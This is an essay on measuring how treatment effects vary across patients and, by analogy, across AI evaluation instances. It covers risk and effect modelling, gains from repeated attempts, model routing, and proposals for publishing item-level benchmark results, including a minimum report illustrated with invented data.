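Researchers reporting a trial usually look for differences in benefit by comparing the treatment's effect in men and women, in older and younger patients, and so on. Making many such comparisons is likely to produce false positives, as is testing many problems at once.

These comparisons also miss real differences. If two subgroups each contain half the patients, the estimated effect in each has twice the variance of the overall estimate, so the difference between them has four times the variance. Detecting a difference as large as the overall effect therefore takes four times as many patients, and detecting a difference half that size takes 16 times as many, the figure Gelman and colleagues cite.

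A less obvious weakness is that subgroups defined by one variable tend to have similar risks. Suppose ten independent risk factors are each present in half the patients, and each multiplies a patient's risk by 1.5. Splitting the patients by any one factor gives two groups whose risks differ by only a factor of 1.5. But patients with at least seven of the factors have about seven times the risk of patients with at most three. If the benefit depends on risk, it will look nearly the same in every row of the subgroup table, even though it varies greatly between patients.

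The table is also hard to use. A 75-year-old woman with diabetes belongs to three of its subgroups, which may suggest three different effects.

### Risk modelling

An expert panel published guidance on risk modelling and effect modelling, two methods that use many patient characteristics at once (Kent, Paulus and colleagues, 2020, *The predictive approaches to treatment effect heterogeneity (PATH) statement*).

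Risk modelling starts with a formula that predicts each patient's outcome from characteristics $x_1,\dots,x_p$ recorded before treatment:

$$\text{risk}=f(\alpha+\ell),\qquad \ell=\beta_1x_1+\dots+\beta_px_p .$$

Here $f$ converts any number into a probability, and $\ell$ is the patient's risk score. The formula leaves out which treatment the patient received. The researchers then sort the patients by predicted risk, usually into quarters, and compare treated and untreated patients within each quarter. To test whether the relative effect changes with risk, they fit a second formula, in which $t$ is 1 for treated patients and 0 for the others:

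$$\text{risk}=f(\alpha+\beta_t t+\beta_\ell\,\ell+\delta\,\ell\,t) .$$

If $\delta$ is zero, the treatment has the same relative effect at every level of risk. The absolute benefit can still vary greatly, as in the first hypothetical trial, and it matters more than the relative effect for the patient's decision.

Huber, Beilstein and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond One-Variable-at-a-Time Subgroup Analyses*, applied these steps to a trial of alteplase, a drug that dissolves blood clots, in 3,010 stroke patients. The shares of treated and untreated patients who were alive and independent after six months differed by only 1.5 percentage points, which could easily be chance. But the drug's effect varied with patients' predicted chance of recovery (P = 0.0003). It seemed to help patients with a poor outlook and may have harmed those with the best. Analyzing subgroups by age or sex missed most of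 this variation because predicted chances of recovery overlapped so much between the subgroups.

The PATH statement uses as its example a trial of early invasive treatment in 1,810 heart patients. The trial showed an overall benefit, but the lower-risk half of patients did not benefit, and the highest-risk eighth benefited most. The average effect was close to the effect seen in only one of the four risk groups, the third.

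The panel advises using a risk formula from earlier research if a good one exists. Otherwise, researchers can fit one to all the patients in the trial, but not to the untreated patients alone. A formula fitted only to untreated patients partly reflects chance variation in their outcomes, so those who did badly by chance tend to be placed in the high-risk group. This is another case of regression to the mean, and it makes the treatment look better in that group than it is.

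The panel also advises caution when a trial finds no overall benefit. In a longer explanation of the statement, Kent, van Klaveren and colleagues (2020) cite a study in which risk modelling found nothing clinically useful in any of 18 such trials. They make an exception for treatments that can both cause and prevent the outcome, such as clot-dissolving drugs, which restore blood flow but can also cause bleeding in the brain.

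### Effect modelling

Effect modelling lets every characteristic change the effect of the treatment separately:

$$\text{risk}=f\Big(\alpha+\beta_t t+\sum_j\beta_jx_j+\sum_j\delta_jx_j\,t\Big) .$$

The researchers fit this formula to the trial data, then calculate each patient's risk twice, once with $t=0$ and once with $t=1$. If a patient's predicted risk is 12% without treatment and 9% with it, the predicted benefit is three percentage points.

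Effect modelling can find patterns that risk modelling misses, since two patients with the same overall risk may respond differently. For example, in trials of steroids for pneumonia, the benefit depended strongly on a blood marker of inflammation that the risk formula did not include. But effect modelling must estimate a separate $\delta_j$ for every characteristic, and a trial large enough to measure the average effect is usually too small for that. The fitted formula then reproduces chance patterns in the data and predicts large benefits for some patients and harm for others, even if the treatment does nothing.

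Researchers can reduce this problem by shrinking the estimated $\delta_j$ towards zero, or by using one set of patients to define the groups and another to measure the effects. The panel makes a firm recommendation only for characteristics already known to change the effect, such as the delay before a stroke patient receives a clot-dissolving drug.

### Checking the predictions on other patients

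Selby, Maas and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Modeling of Heterogeneous Treatment Effects in RCTs*, reviewed 65 reports, covering 162 trials, that cited the PATH statement. They judged whether each claim of heterogeneity was credible by considering how many characteristics the researchers had tested, whether earlier evidence supported those characteristics, whether the researchers had chosen cutoffs in advance and whether chance could explain the result.

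| | Risk modelling | Effect modelling |
|---|---|---|
| Analyses | 31 | 41 |
| Claimed heterogeneity | 23 | 31 |
| Credible claims | 20 (87%) | 10 (32%) |

The gap is partly a result of the criteria themselves. Risk modelling tests one characteristic, the risk score, and there are good prior reasons to expect the absolute benefit to depend on it. The effect models tested a median of 17 characteristics. With 17 independent tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false positive is 58%. The percentages therefore show how well the analyses met the criteria, not how often their predictions were right. Two of the reviewers had helped produce the PATH statement.

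External validation, or testing the predictions on patients whose data weren't used to build the model, made the largest difference for effect models. Nine of the ten claims with such a test were credible, compared with one of the 21 without. This association is unsurprising because the reviewers gave the test a lot of weight, but they also found good reasons to do so. Two teams applied the same machine-learning method to the same blood pressure trials, and only one found heterogeneity. In another report, the result changed with the random seed used to start the algorithm.

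Some of the credible findings could change treatment. In 19 of the reports, the trials had shown an overall benefit, but the models identified a subgroup, ranging from 5% to 67% of patients, who could expect no benefit or possibly net harm. Patients at higher risk did not always benefit more. In one trial, implanted defibrillators mainly helped heart failure patients whose risk was between the 40th and 80th percentiles. Selby and colleagues suggest that some patients at very high risk may be too ill for treatment to help.

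### Baseline success in place of baseline risk

For an AI system, the baseline success probability $p$ can take the place of baseline risk. An evaluator runs the baseline several times on each instance, groups the instances by success rate, and uses fresh runs to measure the intervention's effect in each group.

Medicine's rule that the benefit grows with risk doesn't carry over to repeated attempts. The gain in pass@$k$ over a single attempt is

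$$g_k(p)=1-(1-p)^k-p=(1-p)\big[1-(1-p)^{k-1}\big] .$$

The factor $1-p$ is the baseline risk of failure, and the factor in brackets is the share of that risk that the extra attempts remove. In Kent and colleagues' first trial, this share was 25% for every patient, but here it depends on $p$. With ten attempts, it is 90% at $p=0.23$ but only 9% at $p=0.01$. The hardest instances have the highest baseline risk, but extra attempts remove little of it.

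Setting the derivative of the gain to zero gives

$$k(1-p)^{k-1}=1,\qquad\text{so}\qquad p^*=1-k^{-1/(k-1)} .$$

| Attempts | $p$ with the largest gain | Largest gain (points) | Gain at $p=0.01$ | Gain at $p=0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 25 | 1 | 9 |
| 3 | 0.42 | 38 | 2 | 10 |
| 10 | 0.23 | 70 | 9 | 10 |
| 100 | 0.05 | 95 | 62 | 10 |

The difficulty at which repeated attempts help most rises with the number of attempts. If ten attempts help most on instances of middling difficulty, 100 will help most on harder ones.

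The gains from other interventions vary with $p$ in different ways. If a revision step has the same correction rate $c$ and corruption rate $\gamma$ on every instance, its gain is $(1-p)c-p\gamma$, which is largest where the baseline always fails, as in medicine's rule. A vote among eleven answers to a two-option question gains most at $p=0.71$ and loses most at $p=0.29$. Using all three interventions only on "hard" instances would therefore be a good choice for the revision step but a bad one for the vote. For the ten attempts, the result would depend on how hard the instances were.

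Instances with the same $p$ can also respond differently. A model may solve each of two problems 30% of the time, failing one because it makes arithmetic slips and the other because it has to guess a fact. Asking it to check its work may help only with the slips.

Watson and Holmes (2020), in *Graphing and reporting heterogeneous treatment effects through reference classes*, describe two refinements that also work for AI. They rank patients by risk instead of dividing them into quarters, and estimate the effect in a window that slides along the ranking. This avoids sudden jumps between groups. In a large trial of malaria treatments in African children, artesunate, the better drug, saved considerably more lives per 100 patients among those at higher risk of death.

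Their other refinement estimates the average effect for a population with a different mix of risks. Each patient gets a weight proportional to $e^{\lambda Q}$, where $Q$ runs from 0 for the lowest risk to 1 for the highest. An AI developer who expects harder tasks next month could weight test instances the same way. With $\lambda=2$, the hardest instance counts 7.4 times as much as the easiest. Weighting loses some precision, which Watson and Holmes measure by the effective sample size, $(\sum w_i)^2/\sum w_i^2$. With these weights, 500 instances have an effective sample size of about 381.

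### Human error rates

If evaluators sort instances by a model's own results, the groups differ for every model and depend on how the baseline is set up, and the evaluators need extra runs to avoid regression to the mean. A difficulty measure from outside the system avoids these problems, as a risk formula from earlier research does in medicine.

In *KCSAT-ML*, Park, Kim and Kim (2026) used human error rates. They collected 664 maths problems from South Korea's college entrance exam, 339 of which have official error rates from national cohorts of hundreds of thousands of students. They compared models that had to answer almost immediately with the same or related models that could reason at length.

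The reasoning models wrote about 100 more tokens for each additional percentage point of human error, but the gain in accuracy peaked at moderate difficulty. This resembles the curve for repeated attempts, although the mechanism may differ. Models could answer some of the easy problems without reasoning, and reasoning still failed on some of the hardest.

Extra reasoning also made the model worse on some of the easier problems. Of the 204 problems that fewer than 60% of students got wrong, Qwen3-VL-32B usually solved 11 (5.4%) without reasoning but usually failed them with it. Without reasoning, its accuracy on the full set was only 6.5%, or about 22 problems. If the comparison used the same baseline, reasoning may have stopped the model from solving about half the problems it could already solve. It gained far more on other problems, raising its overall accuracy to 61.7%.

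Human difficulty is only a rough guide to how difficult a problem is for models. Human error rates accounted for 27% of the variation between problems in average model accuracy without extended reasoning, and 18% with it. The examiners' own point values accounted for less, 15% and 5%. Human error rates are therefore useful for defining groups in advance, but they can't replace measured success rates, so an evaluator making a claim about one problem still has to run the model on it.

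### Patients and instances

In their PATH paper, Kent, van Klaveren and colleagues avoid the phrase "individual treatment effect", because an ordinary trial can't observe one. They write instead of an "individualized" effect, which is a conditional average treatment effect given all the recorded characteristics. Watson and Holmes describe the resulting dilemma, in which a narrow window around a patient includes only similar people but makes the estimate noisy. If the window contains only that patient, the estimate has infinite variance, because there is only one outcome.

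An AI evaluator can avoid this dilemma by running both conditions repeatedly on the same instance, without a risk formula or similar problems. The estimate still applies only to that exact prompt and system, and a small change to either may require new runs.

Repeated runs also let evaluators test a prediction directly. If a model of effects predicts that an intervention will help on a new problem, they can run the problem with and without the intervention and compare the results. Medical researchers can only compare groups of patients with similar predicted effects.

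### Choosing an intervention for each instance

A live system mostly receives instances that nobody has tested. To choose an intervention for each one, the developer has to predict the effect from the instance's features, much as a doctor does for a new patient.

Predictions are useful only if they change decisions. Kent, van Klaveren and colleagues give an example in which the average risk is 25% and a treatment is worth its burdens only if it lowers risk by at least three percentage points. If the treatment removes 15% of the risk, patients need a baseline risk of at least 20% to benefit enough, and almost half fall below that. If it removes 50%, the threshold is 6%, and treating everyone is nearly as good as choosing whom to treat. By the same reasoning, choosing per instance helps a developer most when an intervention's average benefit barely outweighs its drawbacks.

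The prediction must also concern the intervention's effect, not just the outcome. A classifier may predict almost perfectly which problems the baseline will fail, but if the intervention helps equally on all problems, these predictions are useless for choosing where to apply it. Kent, van Klaveren and colleagues therefore recommend grouping cases by predicted benefit and comparing predicted with observed benefit in each group.

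The best-studied version of this choice for AI is routing, or sending each query to one of several models. Lee (2026), in *Most of the LLM Routing Gap Is Task Type*, ran 14 models twice on 294 questions, covering seven types of task in Korean, English and Hindi. Even with identical settings, 5.37% of the scores changed between the two runs, so Lee counted a question as solved only if the model got it right both times.

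| Rule for choosing the model | Questions solved |
|---|---|
| Best single model for everything | 245 |
| Best model for each task type | 266 |
| Best model for each task type and language | 268 |
| Best model for each question, in hindsight | 274 |

A fixed choice for each task type recovers 21 of the 29 questions that perfect routing could add. Seven of the remaining eight are coding problems. A cheaper table of fixed choices solved 262 questions for $3.33, while the best single model cost $7.69.

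These results suggest that a per-question router could gain little more, but they probably overstate the value of the table. Lee chose the best model for each task type using the same questions that measured the gain. Suppose 14 equally good models each have an independent 50% chance of solving each of 77 disputed questions, 11 of each type. Picking the best model for each type afterwards would appear to solve about 12 more questions than the best single model, but would gain nothing on new questions. Each task type also came from a single dataset, so the table may partly reflect the datasets' formats. Lee acknowledges both limitations.

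The hindsight figure has a similar bias. If 14 models each have an independent 20% chance of solving a question, at least one will succeed 96% of the time in a single run, but no router can do better than 20%. Requiring the same model to be right in two runs lowers the 96% to 44%, which is still too high. This bias may help explain another result that Lee cites, from a comparison of 21 routing methods on five benchmarks. The top five methods were within 0.22 percentage points of one another on average, and the best was still 10 to 30 points below the hindsight figure.

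The evidence therefore supports choosing by task type more than by instance. Choosing by instance can still work, as Zhang's gate for revising BoolQ answers did, but another of Zhang's gates lost the whole gain from revision. A developer can test whether a per-instance rule works better by comparing it with a fixed choice for each task type, on new instances and with several runs of each option.

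## What to publish beside the average

A developer can use someone else's evaluation to choose an intervention by task type or instance only if the evaluator published more than the aggregate result. The argument for publishing per-instance results has five premises: effects vary between instances, the variation matters to some decision, nobody can recover it from aggregates, evaluators can measure it above the noise, and the benefits of publishing it outweigh the drawbacks. If any premise fails for a given intervention, the average may be enough.

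### When the average is enough

Some steering vectors have the opposite of their intended effect on a third of inputs, so effects can vary greatly between instances. But much of the evidence for variation comes from studies that chose or built instances likely to reveal it, such as those by Xu and colleagues and by Gema and colleagues. That evidence doesn't establish how much the effects of a typical intervention vary. If two runs per condition show a spread in effects across instances that is close to zero, the average describes every instance well.

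Variation also doesn't matter to a developer who makes one on-or-off decision for a fixed mix of tasks, without retries, and cares only about the total. An internal test for that decision doesn't need item-level results. But few readers of a published evaluation will be in that position. Burnell and colleagues describe an AI system that was better overall at breast cancer screening than six radiologists but missed several cancers that all six had found. A hospital that wants to replace its radiologists with the system would need different parts of that result from one that wants to use it as a second reader.

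### What totals leave out

Totals can put useful bounds on how many answers an intervention broke, especially if the evaluator reports them by group. Since most of the gain from routing seems to come from task type, a table of group averages would serve many readers.

The drawback is that the evaluator has to guess which groups those readers will want. Item-level results let readers regroup the instances themselves and find faults in the evaluation. In *Every Eval Ever*, Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) reran three models on 14 benchmarks from HELM, a large public evaluation project, and compared the scores with the official ones item by item. On one benchmark, the two sets of records contained different test examples, although both came from the same recipe. On another, the official records for the Pythia model consisted of empty answers, each scored zero.

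Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases*, found a subtler fault in a test of simple deduction, which asks questions such as what a wolf called Emily is afraid of. When they grouped the questions by which models got them right, the groups largely matched the correct answers, with one group for sheep, one for wolf, and one for mouse or cat. Scores on this test may therefore partly reflect which animal a model tends to name. An intervention that changed this tendency could raise or lower the average without changing the model's ability to deduce.

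### Noise, fishing and leaks

Item-level results from a single run are mostly unsuitable for claims about particular items, and publishing them invites such claims. It also encourages readers to search for subgroups that differ, and some differences will look significant by chance. Burnell and colleagues recommend choosing the important features in advance, correcting for multiple comparisons and using a large and varied set of instances. Outside readers can't choose features in advance once the results are public, but they can look for a pattern in half the items and test it on the other half.

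Jiang and colleagues point out that publishing existing results requires no new model runs, only conversion, checking and uploading. Recreating results is much more expensive. Batzner and colleagues estimate that rerunning the evaluations in their database would take about 44 billion tokens and cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. They assume short questions and answers, so agent evaluations would cost far more. But the savings go to other people, not to the evaluator who does the work of publishing. Burnell and colleagues add that researchers fear others will find flaws in their systems or publish a follow-up analysis first. These are reasons to expect that few evaluators will publish voluntarily, even if the total benefit is large.

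A more serious objection is that once test questions are public, later models may train on them and score well without being more capable. Jiang and colleagues reply that developers can filter known questions out of their training data, and that outsiders with item-level results can look for signs of contamination. This helps with honest developers, but one who wants a high score can use the same release to train on the test or to generate similar questions. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post from Canada's innovation ministry, concludes that only withholding a large proportion of a test set substantially reduces the risk.

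This objection applies much more to the text of the items than to their scores. A table of each item's successes with and without the intervention gives a developer nothing to train on. It gives readers most of what they need to judge the intervention, but not enough to judge the test.

### From four guidelines to shared formats

In 2023, Burnell and colleagues recommended that researchers break down results by features likely to affect performance, design benchmarks that vary those features systematically, publish every recorded result for each system on each instance, and publish the instances' labels and annotations. They cited a 2018 analysis that found only 4% of papers at leading AI venues fully reported their results.

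The 2026 proposals add formats and archives. Every Eval Ever is a shared format and public database for evaluation results, and it includes programs that convert logs from three widely used evaluation tools. OpenEval, the archive that accompanies the paper on item-level releases, stores each test item with the models' responses and scores. Jiang and colleagues first reported 10 million responses on 155,000 items, and the latest version of their paper reports 10.7 million responses from 444 models. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) combines results from Every Eval Ever with descriptions of the benchmarks and models, and flags missing information.

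| Proposal | Required or requested | Optional |
|---|---|---|
| Every Eval Ever, summary record | Source, evaluation software, model, score and its meaning | Sampling settings, link to an item-level file |
| Every Eval Ever, item-level file | Item identifier, item text, score | Hash of the content, token use, difficulty label |
| OpenEval | Benchmark name and version, item text, reference answers, responses, scores | Contributor, links, tags |
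| Evaluation Cards | Nothing | Every field |
| ISED guidance | Purpose, method, model and settings, uncertainty and limitations, conflicts of interest | Per-item results not mentioned |

Neither Every Eval Ever nor OpenEval requires repeated runs or a matched baseline, so even a complete record in either format may not show what an intervention did. The rules are deliberately lenient. Reuel and colleagues note that evaluators have historically not adopted forms they must fill in by hand, and a partial record is better than none. But the minimum can be very low. According to EvalEval, the coalition behind Every Eval Ever, a result on a Hugging Face model page needs only a dataset, a task and a value.

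Official guidance has so far concentrated on the quality of the aggregate score. In January 2026, NIST announced draft voluntary practices in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, and one of the three parts covers analysing and reporting results. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the US, the UK and the EU, wrote *Best Practice* (2026) for outside evaluators. It advises them to weigh statistical power against budget when choosing the number of items and trials, but does not cover interpreting results. ISED asks for confidence intervals in almost all evaluations. The closest thing to official support for examining results item by item is a report in which NIST fitted statistical models to the results of 22 language models on three benchmarks, and estimated the difficulty of each item as well as overall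 accuracy.

The evidence of adoption mostly shows that results have been collected. Every Eval Ever holds more than 200,000 results for 22,235 models, but 71% of its runs come from alphaXiv, a website for reading and discussing research papers, so most of the database is probably aggregate scores copied from publications. Averaged across its 31 source formats, only 30% of records give the number of samples behind a score and 23% give the sampling temperature. Reuel and colleagues examined about 102,000 results and found that 96.5% lacked at least one setting needed to reproduce them. For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one organisation had reported a result, so nobody could compare it with another organisation's.

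Stanford AIMS Lab's *Measurement Data Bank* lists 92.1 million item-level responses from 270 benchmarks. Some of its data sets suit the study of interventions. One has results for 12 models on logic problems with and without a solver, and another covers repeated sampling and iterative refinement of code. Others are much less useful, such as one that contributes over 1.1 million of the bank's 8.4 million items but has only ungraded answers from a single model. None of these sources measures what share of new papers publish item-level results, so it isn't known whether the 4% figure has improved.

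### A minimum report

A short report on a single intervention can answer most of the questions that the average leaves open. It starts with the average effect and its confidence interval, calculated from paired differences, and adds seven entries.

| Entry | Reason to include it |
|---|---|
| Paired counts | Gains and losses can cancel in the average |
| Repeats per instance | Readers need them to judge how noisy each result is |
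| Measured null | Some answers change even when the system doesn't |
| Effects by difficulty band, with bands set in advance | Readers can adjust the result to their own mix of tasks |
| Distribution plot | A small gain everywhere and a large gain on a few tasks can have the same average |
| Tail summary | A few severe losses or very expensive runs may matter most |
| Costs as totals | The change in the total determines the bill |

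Suppose a developer wants to know whether a coding agent should write its own tests before it submits a program. Before running the agent, the developer sorts the 200 tasks in the test set by how long a skilled programmer would need: 80 short tasks (under 15 minutes), 80 medium ones (15 minutes to an hour) and 40 long ones. The agent attempts each task ten times without the test-writing step, ten times with it, and ten more times without it to measure the null. The results below are invented.

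The success rate rises from 58% (1,160 of 2,000 runs) to 62% (1,240 of 2,000), an average effect of 4.0 percentage points with a paired 95% confidence interval of 0.9 to 7.1. Separate intervals for the two success rates would be 53% to 63% and 57% to 67%. ISED warns that when such intervals overlap, there may be no statistical reason to think one system better. These overlap a good deal, but the paired interval is more precise and excludes zero.

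For the paired counts, the developer matches the first run in one condition with the first run in the other, the second with the second, and so on.

| Result on the same task | Without the step, then with it | Without the step both times (null) |
|---|---|---|
| Right both times | 930 | 917 |
| Right, then wrong | 230 | 243 |
| Wrong, then right | 310 | 242 |
| Wrong both times | 530 | 598 |

The new step seems to turn 19.8% of right answers wrong, but a plain rerun turns 20.9% wrong. The step corrects 36.9% of wrong answers, compared with 28.8% for the rerun. Measured against the rerun, the step shows a benefit and no sign of harm. A reader who didn't have the rerun's figures would greatly overestimate both the harm and the benefit.

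The distribution of changes on individual tasks shows more. A published plot would give every value, which the following table groups into five ranges.

| Change in successes out of ten | Tasks, with the step | Tasks, null |
|---|---|---|
| Fell by 4 or more | 8 | 5 |
| Fell by 1 to 3 | 36 | 47 |
| No change | 91 | 96 |
| Rose by 1 to 3 | 46 | 47 |
| Rose by 4 or more | 19 | 5 |

The gain comes from a minority of tasks that improved a lot, since small improvements are no more common than in the null. The standard deviation of the changes is 22.6 percentage points with the step and 15.7 in the null. If the step doesn't change the noise, subtracting the variances gives a standard deviation of about 16 points for the real effects. The developer can check that assumption from the variation among the ten runs with the step.

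| Band | Tasks | Success without the step | Success with it | Effect in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 80 | 90% | 87% | −3 (−7 to +1) |
| Medium | 80 | 50% | 60% | +10 (+4 to +16) |
| Long | 40 | 10% | 16% | +6 (0 to +12) |
| All | 200 | 58% | 62% | +4 (+1 to +7) |

A team whose work is 70% short tasks, 20% medium and 10% long can reweight these effects and expect a gain of only 0.5 points. The loss on short tasks could be due to chance, but the 13-point difference between short and medium tasks is very unlikely to be (the 95% interval is 6 to 20 points).

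For the tail summary, the developer reruns the eight tasks whose success rates fell most, 40 times in each condition. Four show no clear change. On the other four, all short, successes fall from 144 of 160 runs (90%) to 50 of 160 (31%). In the original runs, these four tasks lost 24 successes, as many as the whole short band lost on net. Suppose all four already include a test file, and the agent overwrites it. The developer then has a fault to fix, which they could not have found from the average or the paired counts, and can check the explanation on new tasks of the same kind.

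The tail summary should also cover severe failures. If no run across 200 tasks deleted files outside the task's folder, a trigger for that failure could still be present in up to about 1.5% of tasks, however many times the agent attempted each one.

Total token use rises from 60 million to 84 million, or 40%. The 20 runs that use the most tokens account for 6.0 million without the step and 16.8 million with it, so 1% of runs account for 45% of the increase. A cap on tokens per run might avoid much of that increase. Without a cap, the step uses 300,000 extra tokens for each additional success.

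The evaluation uses about 227 million tokens, including the null and the reruns, compared with 14.4 million for one run per condition. At $5 per million tokens, it costs about $1,135 instead of $72. That is small for a decision about a widely used product, but the cost could be prohibitive for tasks that take an agent many hours. Two runs per condition would still support every entry except the claims about particular tasks, which the report should then omit.

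### Results for secret items

Every Eval Ever and OpenEval require the text of each item, so they don't suit the public release of results on a secret test. The simplest alternative is a larger paired table. For each difficulty band, the evaluator publishes how many tasks had each combination of success counts without and with the intervention. With ten runs per condition, each table has 11 rows and 11 columns. It contains no item text, but readers can use it to calculate the average effect, the spread, the number of tasks that got worse, and pass@k for up to ten attempts.

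For more detail, the evaluator can publish a list with one row per item, giving each item's identifier, difficulty band, success counts and token totals. If the identifiers stay the same across reports, readers can see whether two interventions help on the same items. The evaluator should withhold the models' responses as well as the questions, because a response often restates the question.

Some identifiers can reveal an item's answer. A hash is a short code that a program calculates from a text. It is practically impossible to work back from the code to an unknown text, but anyone can hash a guess and see whether it matches. The optional hash in Every Eval Ever combines the question with its reference answer, so someone who has a multiple-choice question could hash it with each option and learn which one is right. Random identifiers avoid this, as do hashes that include a secret key. An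 evaluator can also publish a keyed hash of the whole test file before the first run. An auditor who later receives the file and the key can then confirm that nobody has changed the items.

Publishing results can be dangerous even if the questions are withheld. If a row shows that a filter blocks only one in ten requests on a particular weapons topic, attackers can learn where to try. A band with only two or three items may reveal who wrote them. In either case, the evaluator should merge groups until the rows are harmless, or restrict who sees them. ISED distinguishes three audiences: the public, trusted bodies such as governments, and developers, who may need every detail to fix the system. For the public, it suggests describing how the evaluators built and validated the data set, with metadata and possibly synthetic examples in place of real items.

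Jiang and colleagues suggest releasing part of a test and holding back the rest, giving access to registered researchers, or publishing the items after a fixed delay. If the public and hidden parts are equally difficult, a model that does much better on the public part may have trained on it. They acknowledge that nobody has yet shown how well these safeguards work in practice.

Hashes and paired tables can't show whether the answer key to a secret test is right or whether the items test what the evaluator intended, so someone independent should inspect both. Alternatively, an outside body can hold the items and run the tests itself. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* reports that NIST has begun to do this in a voluntary programme that tests models on data their developers haven't seen. Such a body could publish a paired table for each intervention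 it tests without releasing any questions.
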